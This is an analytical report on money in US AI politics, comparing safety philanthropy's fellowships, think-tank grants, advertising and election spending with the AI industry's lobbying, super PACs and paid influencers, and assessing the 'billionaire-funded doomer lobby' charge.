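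Tim Stretton of POGO, one of the ethics experts who objected, argued that fellows should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress," he said. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and its head of AI policy grants, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. David Skaggs, the former congressman, asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts through a nominally independent foundation.

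Levine replied that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He said Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were its consultants. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. That is harder to reconcile with an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from its first donor.

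The charge that the fellows served the AI labs' profits looks weak. Critics thought a licensing system would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June. A much more plausible explanation is that a donor worried about catastrophe would want people in government who understood the subject. Stretton treated Horizon as a channel for the industry, while later critics have treated it as part of the safety lobby, so its funding, like Anthropic's lobbying, can be counted on either side of the comparison.

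Horizon has grown since then. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists grants of $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and $6.5 million in 2022 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The community foundation does not have to name the donors whose gifts it passes on. Its grant may include some of Open Philanthropy's original money, so adding all these sums could count some of it twice.

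Horizon's spending is a better guide than its funding. It spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). That is more than ten times what the safety groups probably reported for lobbying in 2023. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes, and that fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on.

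By July 2026 a standard fellow earned $130,000 plus $20,000 in stipends, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). A year of one fellow's pay therefore costs about as much as Encode's estimated lobbying in all of 2025.

That money gives an office a dedicated AI staffer, which is rare. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, found that apparently no member of the House employed a personal staffer who worked only on AI, and that Representative Nathaniel Moran was about to hire the first. The influence can also continue after the salary ends. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that everyone who had finished the fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service.

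It is less clear whether the fellows move policy towards what safety donors want. In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act on chip exports. His office did not answer when the paper asked if the fellow had helped shape the bill. Many national security hawks want export controls for their own reasons, so the timing is weak evidence of the fellow's influence. The Examiner also counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and a person close to Horizon told the paper that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism.

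### Fellows with company money behind them

Two months after its Horizon story, Politico reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six AI fellows in the Senate. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in government for 50 years, ran the programme. Two of the six had worked at big technology companies.

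The fellows went to Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, to Senators Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and to the Senate Banking Committee. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI, came up with the idea for the programme. He proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023 and then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies that ended up funding it. The programme was running within about two months. Mundie said he had acted entirely on his own initiative, and OpenAI's spokesperson agreed that he had not acted for OpenAI.

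AAAS said that the companies provided about 35% of the programme's funding and had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows went. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI said much the same. Stretton objected to this funding too, and asked how people would feel if Bank of America paid for staff on the Banking Committee. Mundie defended it by saying that anyone who wants good policy should talk to the people building the technology. That is reasonable, but those people also have the most to lose from a strict law.

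Bordelon did not report how much the companies paid. If each of the six fellows cost $105,000, Horizon's standard salary at the time, the total would have been $630,000 a year and the companies' share about $220,000. Horizon contributed $150,000 of leftover funds. So the best-documented case of company-funded AI fellows was small, and part of the money came from the AI safety side.

Other arrangements were more openly commercial. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had technology fellows in the offices of Representatives Barbara Lee and Bennie Thompson, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, thought this was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. Google and Meta said they had not influenced the choice of fellows or offices.

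Company money is avoidable in this field. TechCongress, which started with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, had stopped taking corporate donations about two years before Bordelon wrote. It also turns away applicants who only want to work on AI. According to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, 15 of its technologists joined congressional offices in 2026.

On the known figures, the safety donors' funding for Horizon is many times larger than any fellowship money traceable to the technology companies, and Horizon's programme has lasted. The companies may fund more fellowships than anyone has counted, since Bordelon found hundreds of outside-funded fellows across the government, many with links to the technology industry.

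Many people on both sides of this argument blame Congress. In 1995, it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave members independent advice. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior staffers called access to nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had.

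### Think tanks and policy research

Open Philanthropy's largest known grants in Washington went to think tanks. The first Politico investigation listed $55 million for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million the next month for biosecurity. These four grants total $112.5 million, well over ten times all the lobbying spending the safety groups have reported.

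Not all of that is AI safety advocacy. CSET studies the AI workforce, China and other security questions, and some of its researchers focus on harms that AI already causes. CSET and RAND both said that donors did not control their findings. The Center for a New American Security, which also took Open Philanthropy's money, said only that it takes no institutional positions on policy and accepts funds from a broad range of sources. But donors can influence a debate without changing anyone's conclusions, by paying for more people to study one problem than another. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's AI Bill of Rights, thought lawmakers might absorb this emphasis without knowing who had paid for it.

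In October 2023, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action, according to the Washington Examiner.

Companies also pay for policy research, but their spending is much harder to trace. A private foundation such as Good Ventures must list its grants in a public tax return, but a company that gives directly to a think tank does not have to, and the think tank may keep its donors' names private. As a result, safety philanthropy looks larger relative to industry funding than it is, by an unknown amount.

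Some companies do the research under their own name. Microsoft runs the AI Economy Institute, which its *About Us* page calls the company's "flagship think tank", and offers the institute's work on jobs, education and productivity to policymakers. Microsoft says the institute's first group had 24 scholars in 14 project teams but gives no budget. The listed subjects don't include catastrophic risk, though research on how AI helps the economy may still affect how much regulation legislators are willing to impose.

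Lobbying reports show only part of what trade associations spend on influence. The Information Technology Industry Council reported spending $2.7 million on lobbying in 2023, compared with $80,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to a TIME article that Espiritdescali reposted. The council's reports would not include spending on research, conferences or advertising that it did not prepare for lobbying. Members' dues can pay for all of these, and no public document shows how much of the dues went to AI.

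Think tanks also teach people who already work in Congress. The R Street Institute runs a six-week course for congressional staff that examines AI policy "through a market-oriented lens", according to its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that the Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staffers and sponsors a network for more senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Neither source gives a budget for these programs.

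Safety donors are clearly ahead in the think-tank money that anyone can trace. Whether they are ahead overall is anyone's guess.

### Advertising

Most advertising about AI laws also stays out of the reports, except when a filer uses the tax definitions.

| Campaign | Start | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Build American AI, first advertisements | October 2025 | at least $10 million planned by spring 2026 |
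| Future of Life Institute, "Protect What's Human" | February 2026 | up to $8 million |
| Public First Action, conservative AI project | July 2026 | $15 million |
| Build American AI, data centres | August 2026 | "millions", no exact figure |

*Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) lists Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina as the campaign's first states. The launch statement covers lost jobs, manual work and children's attachment to chatbots, and barely mentions the extreme risks the institute was founded to prevent. In North Carolina, the institute spent $1.2 million on television, streaming and online advertisements aimed at state lawmakers, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026).

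Public First Action's $15 million project is meant to win Republicans' support for AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Anthropic is the group's largest known donor, so some of this "safety" money may come from a frontier lab.

On the industry side, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI planned to spend eight figures on advertising within months of its launch, mainly to argue for federal rules instead of state ones. Curi (2026), in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, reported that the group still had about $50 million in cash in August 2026. Its data-centre campaign, which started in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, also pays for research and grassroots work. Wilkins (2026), in *Billionaires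 Pouring Money Into Ads*, noted that the group had not disclosed the campaign's exact cost.

If Build American AI spent $10 million by the spring, its total is about $60 million, two to three times the $23 million announced for the two safety campaigns. The comparison is rough because it sets one group's cash against two campaigns' budgets and leaves out any advertising the companies buy themselves. The industry probably still outspends safety advocates on advertising, but by a much smaller margin than on lobbying.

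### Paid online creators

Both sides also pay people with large online audiences. The Washington Post reported in April 2026 that safety groups were recruiting YouTube and TikTok creators to talk about AI risk (The Philadelphia Inquirer republished the story as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*). The Frame Fellowship, a programme in Berkeley, supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output in that time dealt with AI's effects on society.

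ControlAI has drawn far more views by paying creators than through its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Post did not report what either cost. Creators who accept sponsorship don't always agree with the sponsor. SciShow's Hank Green said he leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe that AI would kill everyone.

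The Future of Life Institute is the only safety group here with a published budget for this kind of work. It funded 30 media projects in about a year, and its application form listed planned spending of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. That is about as much as the narrow total for safety groups' lobbying in 2025.

On the other side, Build American AI offered creators $5,000 for each optimistic post, according to *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article scornful of both camps on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The article also recounts a video in which the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said a lobbying firm had offered her a large fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. She refused the offer, which came with a script already written. The firm would not name its client, so nobody can say whether a safety group was behind it.

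The largest known operation mostly helped the industry. Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic in November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. Dowdell found that the shortened links in their posts passed through the same tracking address before reaching the article. Some of the final links carried a tag naming Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for each click or sign-up.

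Dowdell found at least two dozen AI campaigns, and only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. Most posts did not mention payment. One post that did mention it named Build American AI, and others promoted articles by an adviser to a group linked to David Sacks. Several campaigns defended Nvidia's chip sales to China. Others attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", so some of the money was spent against leading AI companies.

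Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog that is often critical of AI companies, but anyone can check its link-tracing method. The links are good evidence that one firm ran these campaigns, but much weaker evidence of who commissioned most of them. Urban Legend declined to comment. Radauskas (2026) also treated the payments as allegations in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*. There is no total for either side, and too many deals are secret to say which spends more.

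### Advisers who never register

Some people regularly brief Congress without legally counting as lobbyists. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was unfinished. Alstott would not have met the legal test for a lobbyist if these conversations took up less than a fifth of his working time, even though discussing a legislative proposal with that many staffers sounds like lobbying.

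Information that the government requires or requests doesn't count as a lobbying contact, according to a guide by the Children's Hospital Association. This exemption covers both safety researchers and OpenAI engineers who answer a committee's questions. It may help the industry more, since members of Congress often turn to famous companies first.

The time test has the opposite effect, because big companies already have registered lobbyists and must report all their staff's lobbying time, while a think tank or university with no registered lobbyist reports nothing. If each of the 202.5 safety-minded researchers in Green-Lowe's count spent a tenth of their time talking to officials, their combined time would equal that of about 20 full-time lobbyists, and none of them would have to register. Nobody has measured how much time they spend talking to officials.

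## How does election spending change the comparison?

The two sides look much more evenly matched in election spending than in lobbying. In the 2025–26 election cycle, the main industry network, Leading the Future, spent $37.6 million for or against candidates for Congress. Public First, the main AI safety network, spent $26.4 million. That is a ratio of 1.4 to one, compared with about 15 to one for lobbying if a quarter of Big Tech's lobbying concerned AI.

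### How AI money moved into elections

Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that technology money used to reach campaigns mainly through executives' personal donations and companies' own PACs. In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry made a bigger effort through its super PAC, Fairshake, which built up a huge fund, supported friendly candidates in both parties and punished critics.

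Leading the Future copied that model in August 2025 and shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's spending tracker. The group supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Late in the campaign it added Building the Future to support candidates who favour data centres.

Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. Some individual donors had the same motive. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving because he feared politicians would stay silent about AI if "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" might attack them.

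Election spending far exceeds the safety groups' lobbying budgets. Public First spent $15 million on one House candidate, more than 11 times what the groups in the narrow total spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

### Leading the Future: pledged, raised and spent

Articles about Leading the Future use at least six different totals.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $100 million | Money promised at the launch in August 2025 |
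| $125 million | The network's own total for 2025, including its nonprofit |
| $50.1 million | Gifts to the lead super PAC in 2025 |
| $50.8 million | Gifts to all the network's super PACs in 2025 |
| $75.8 million | Gifts to all its super PACs in 2025–26 |
| $37.6 million | Spending for or against federal candidates in 2025–26 |

The $50.1 million figure comes from Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which the super PAC filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Four donors gave $12.5 million each: Andreessen Horowitz's two founders, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Brockman's wife, Anna. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. Interest brought total receipts to $50.3 million, the figure used in some news stories.

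Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports $50.8 million because it includes $750,000 that two more donors gave to the sister super PACs. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* also reports $50.1 million, but that figure covers only corporate gifts over the whole cycle. These appear to be $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $100,000 from Perplexity, excluding the Brockmans' gifts.

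The Washington news site NOTUS reported that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025 and to have $70 million left. Its super PACs held $49.6 million, so its nonprofit, Build American AI, would have held about $20 million. The $125 million is harder to explain, because the network would have had to spend $55 million within months of its launch, and its super PACs had spent very little by then.

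The claim probably included money that had been promised but not yet given. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026, and Brockman planned to give a second $25 million but later cancelled it. Those two amounts would explain most of the difference, and the nonprofit's own donations could explain the rest. The $100 million launch figure reported by Fortune (2025) fits the same pattern of two $50 million instalments.

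Citation Needed's tracker gives a total of $80.8 million for the whole cycle, but this double-counts a $5 million transfer from Leading the Future to Think Big. Removing the duplicate leaves $75.8 million, which matches the total in an earlier version of the tracker, *Networks*. Four people supplied about 99% of the $75.8 million.

The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That leaves about $18 million that it neither kept nor spent on federal candidates. Some of it must have paid for staff and consultants, and some went to state politics, including a PAC that supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

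### Public First Action and Guardrails Alliance

Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the safety network, announced in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check that total against FEC filings because the group is a 501(c)(4). Anthropic announced a second $20 million donation in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). If the June figure is right, this should have brought the total to at least $100 million, including $40 million from Anthropic.

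Anthropic barred the group from using either gift to influence federal elections. The group could easily comply, since by its own account it had at least $60 million from other donors. But the condition has a limited effect, because Anthropic's money can pay for issue advertising and staff, which would free more of the other donors' money for campaigns.

Public First Action's super PACs are Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First. They raised about $29.7 million by the end of September, excluding transfers among themselves, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. About $24.3 million of that, or 82%, came from Public First Action itself. The "dark money" complaint about election spending therefore applies much more to the safety side than to Leading the Future.

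The super PACs' named donors include many people who build AI. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and Transformer lists five other Anthropic employees who together gave about $2.2 million. Brad Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also given to the network. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. That may be true, but the public figures don't make it clear.

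By 1 December, Jobs and Democracy had spent $18.5 million on races. Defending Our Values had spent $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. This report uses their combined total, $26.4 million, for the Public First network.

Guardrails Alliance is newer and smaller. It launched in June 2026 with about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million (The Next Web, *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest*, 2026). Its super PAC held less than $400,000 at the end of that month (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), so most of the money was probably in its nonprofit arm or still to come. By October, the super PAC and nonprofit together had raised $11.7 million.

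The group ran advertisements about candidates' positions on AI, while the two larger networks' television and digital advertisements mostly avoided the subject (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*).

### The $180 million and the $48 million

Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits by September 2026. This industry total includes Anthropic's gifts, even though they went to the safety side.

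That total may be the sum of Leading the Future's $75.8 million, Anthropic's $40 million and Meta's political spending fund. *Paying for Power*, a Reform Compass newsletter article, reports that Meta put more than $65 million into at least four super PACs. The three amounts come to about $181 million, though the match could be a coincidence. If it is not, about 22% of the "Big AI" money went to the safety side.

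On the other side, Curi reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by October. This total seems to mix money spent with money raised, because it includes Guardrails Alliance, for which the article gives only the amount raised, $11.7 million. Public First had spent roughly $23 million to $26 million by then, so individual donors and other groups would have to account for the remaining $10 million to $13 million. Axios did not say who prepared the analysis, which makes it hard to check.

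The industry's $180 million is nearly four times the safety side's $48 million, but that ratio doesn't measure spending. The $180 million includes Anthropic's gifts to the safety side, and much of it had not yet been spent. According to Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs*, 17 groups had raised more than $237 million by June and spent about $54 million.

### The gap with election money included

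An election cycle lasts two years, so the lobbying figures must also cover two years. The table uses each side's 2025 lobbying spending as the estimate for 2026. The safety groups and the AI labs have both increased their lobbying, but the safety groups' increase is small compared with the election spending, and the table excludes the labs.

| Industry dollars per safety dollar | Lobbying only | Lobbying plus the two election networks |
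|---|---|---|
| All lobbying by Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft | 51–67 | about 6 |
| A quarter of that lobbying | 13–17 | about 2.5 |

In the bottom row, the companies spent about $33 million on lobbying over two years, and adding Leading the Future's $37.6 million brings the total to $71 million. The narrow set of safety groups spent $2.0 million to $2.6 million on lobbying, and Public First's $26.4 million brings their side to about $29 million. Election spending therefore makes up more than nine-tenths of the safety side's total.

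The gap may be smaller still, because groups outside the two networks also spent money. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The two networks account for $64 million of that, and at least some of the other $15 million came from supporters of regulation. A super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen had spent nearly $2 million by June to support Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom Leading the Future opposed.

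*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports more than $29 million in spending from pro-AI groups and $21 million from AI-sceptic groups. This count appears to leave out the Bores race, since Bores is not one of the only two candidates it names as receiving more than $1 million from sceptics. Adding the two networks' spending on his race gives about $37 million for the pro-AI groups and $36 million for the sceptics. Some of those sceptics may care more about data centres than about catastrophic risk, so $36 million is probably the highest reasonable estimate for the safety side.

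Counting spending on state elections would push the ratio back towards the industry. The table excludes the money Meta has given to super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California.

Another common figure, $250 million, covers both cryptocurrency and AI. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, attributes $170.5 million of it to cryptocurrency groups, which leaves about $79 million for AI.

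### Where the two sides met

Leading the Future and Public First spent against each other in at least two districts. Leading the Future got the result it wanted in both, although Public First spent more.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| Florida's 25th District, general election | $0.26 million for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat | $0.86 million for Scott Singer, a Republican | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

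The New York primary in June was the most expensive House primary of the cycle, with more than $40 million in outside spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) put the two networks' share at $21.3 million, but Transformer's later figure for Public First raises it to about $23 million. The industry network had targeted Bores, who finished second to Micah Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give the network a nominee who opposes regulation.

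In Florida, the industry network supported the Democrat and the safety network supported the Republican. Public First had also spent $740,000 against another Republican, Daniel Franzese, which brought its total in the district to about $1.6 million.

Guardrails Alliance advertised in Montana, where Leading the Future spent $590,000 to support Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate for the House. Flint conceded to his Democratic opponent.

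Both networks spent most of their money before the autumn. Sledge found that they put $50.7 million into primaries and that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

The most the network spent in a close race was about $5 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. Public First's super PACs stayed out of that race, but they backed Pete Ricketts, the Republican senator from Nebraska, who won.

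In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Gil (2026) noted in *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* that AI was not the only reason, since Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate.

The networks' win rates look better when they include safe seats. By the end of June, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Bores was the only one of Public First's candidates to lose. Such rates can be misleading. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

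## Is there a billionaire-funded "doomer lobby"?

A handful of very rich donors have paid for most of the work on catastrophic AI risk, so "billionaire-funded" is largely accurate. "Lobby" is much less accurate, at least as a description of the $1 billion usually cited with the phrase. That figure combines about ten years of grants, many of them for research and training, with a cryptocurrency gift valued at its 2021 price. The safety groups in the narrow total reported at most about $2.4 million of federal lobbying from late 2023 to the end of 2025.

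### How the charge began

The charge took shape in 2023, after two open letters. In March, the Future of Life Institute called on AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. The Center for AI Safety later published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of the top AI companies signed it.

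Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter "AI Panic", examined the funding in *2023*, a year-end essay for Techdirt. She described a "well-oiled" machine that carried extreme claims from the press, through lobbyists, to politicians. She wrote that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds, and that effective altruist organisations had given the field half a billion dollars since 2014. Politico had begun reporting on Open Philanthropy's congressional fellows that autumn.

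In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt mostly urged reporters to tell readers who is issuing a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds that person. That is a fair request, and it applies equally to executives who play down the danger.

David Sacks went further in November 2025, writing on X that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured and citing Weiss-Blatt's research as proof. She had counted money for efforts to study or reduce existential risk, but according to Roytburg, Sacks said the same money had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Sacks also pointed to polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

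The polling is weak evidence because China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much effective altruists spend in each, including how freely people can criticise a technology the government promotes. A better test would be whether American opinion changed as the money arrived, but Sacks did not offer such a test.

Open Philanthropy told Fortune that technology had "drastically improved human well-being" and that AI could speed up science and economic growth. It said AI also posed unprecedented risks and that the organization supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. In the statement, Open Philanthropy rejected the charge of doom-mongering but did not dispute the sums.

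Matthew Adelstein, a college student with a popular newsletter on effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which the billionaires don't talk about. If so, the donors' money can't explain most of the distrust. He also said that wealthy people's belief in a serious risk "isn't an argument against it."

Adelstein's point about public opinion is weaker now than it was in 2025, though his point about wealthy people doesn't depend on polling. A Politico poll that Forlini cited in September 2026 found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

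### What is in the billion dollars?

Weiss-Blatt has published several totals. An undated post on X, copied on a bookmark page called *Test Information Space*, gives the later ones.

| Weiss-Blatt's total | Years | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $500 million | 2014–2023 | Grants from four effective altruist funders |
| $883 million | Not stated | Grants, with no list of sources |
| $1.1 billion | Mixed | The first total plus $665 million for the Future of Life Institute |
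| $1.5 billion | Mixed | The second total plus the same $665 million |

The first total looks sound. Weiss-Blatt compiled it from the funders' websites and two public grant databases, leaving out grants for work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the smaller Long-Term Future Fund, and Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic book chapter by Campos and Schiff, puts Open Philanthropy's grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. That is about two-thirds of Weiss-Blatt's total, which fits her account.

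The $883 million is harder to judge because the post gives neither years nor sources.

None of these totals separates technical research from policy work or from "field-building", which means training people and setting up organisations to establish a field. According to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy's money went to training for young researchers, conferences, internships, academic research, and older institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The field worked mainly on technical questions until ChatGPT appeared, after which funders quickly increased their policy grants. A total that stops in 2023 therefore consists mostly of money given before that increase.

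Individual grants give a rough idea of how much of the money went to policy work. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and $5.5 million to RAND for work on AI. If Weiss-Blatt's first total includes both grants, they make up about a fifth of it, and even that money paid for research at think tanks. The total probably also includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which would be about 6% of it. OpenAI's president later became one of the main donors to Leading the Future.

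### The $665 million gift

The jump past $1 billion comes from one donation. In May 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave SHIB, a meme cryptocurrency, to the Future of Life Institute. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Grant Received* values the gift at $665.8 million, the same amount as the institute's reported endowment for that year.

The usual way to value a gift of tokens is to multiply the number of tokens by their market price when they arrive. For a very large holding, that can overstate what the owner will get, because selling so many tokens pushes the price down. Longterm Wiki also mentions, without confirming it, that the institute turned the tokens into about $500 million. If that is right, Weiss-Blatt's two larger totals fall to about $1.0 billion and $1.4 billion.

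The gift also shouldn't be added to the other totals, because those count grants that funders have paid out, while the $665 million is what one organisation received. Most of it could have stayed unspent for years without influencing anyone. When the institute does make grants, counting both the gift and the grants would count the same money twice. The institute spent an estimated $360,000 at most on federal lobbying in 2025, or about 0.05% of the gift.

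Weiss-Blatt's essays give conflicting accounts of the institute's funding. In the one from the end of 2023, Weiss-Blatt writes that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of it. Campos and Schiff record a $10 million gift from Musk around 2015, which would be less than 2% of his and Buterin's gifts combined. The 90% figure can only apply to a period that excludes Buterin's tokens.

### A decade against a year

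Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft reported $66.6 million of federal lobbying in 2025. If a quarter of that concerned AI, they outspent the "doomer lobby" on AI lobbying by 15 to one. Comparing the full $66.6 million with $1 billion happens to give the same ratio in the opposite direction, which would suggest that the "doomers" outspend Big Tech.

The comparison sets ten years of every kind of spending against one year of a single kind. Weiss-Blatt's $500 million averages about $50 million a year. That is a lot for a small field, but it paid for laboratories and scholarships as well as advocacy. A comparable total for the companies would have to include all their spending since 2014 on AI research, university grants and publicity. OpenAI's founding donations alone would add $1 billion, according to Campos and Schiff.

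Through 2025, the narrow set of safety groups reported lobbying spending equal to at most about 0.25% of Sacks's $1 billion. The wide set reported less than 0.5%.

### Where the donors are

The critics are mostly right about the funding. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have supplied most of Coefficient Giving's $7 billion, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, though that sum covers all the organisation's causes, not only AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started with money from Jaan Tallinn, expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Many safety groups would close if two or three donors stopped funding them. The Center for AI Policy closed after the big grantmakers declined to support it.

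The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, also sees the concentration of funding as a problem. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded" and argued that new donors would make the coalition more effective. A funder has an obvious reason to say that its field needs more money, but one trying to keep control of a movement would be unlikely to seek out other donors.

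Some of the field has other backers. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or research programmes, and that investors put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Little of this money is likely to reach groups that campaign for new laws, so it does little to weaken the charge against the advocates.

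Weiss-Blatt herself names an exception, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area called Stop AI. Her December 2025 article, collected on the same page as *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), described the group as run by volunteers and without the usual billionaire backers. It had four full-time members and about 15 part-time helpers. It was also among the most radical groups, and once proposed life imprisonment for anyone who trained a neural network above a certain size. So a group can hold extreme views about AI without large donations.

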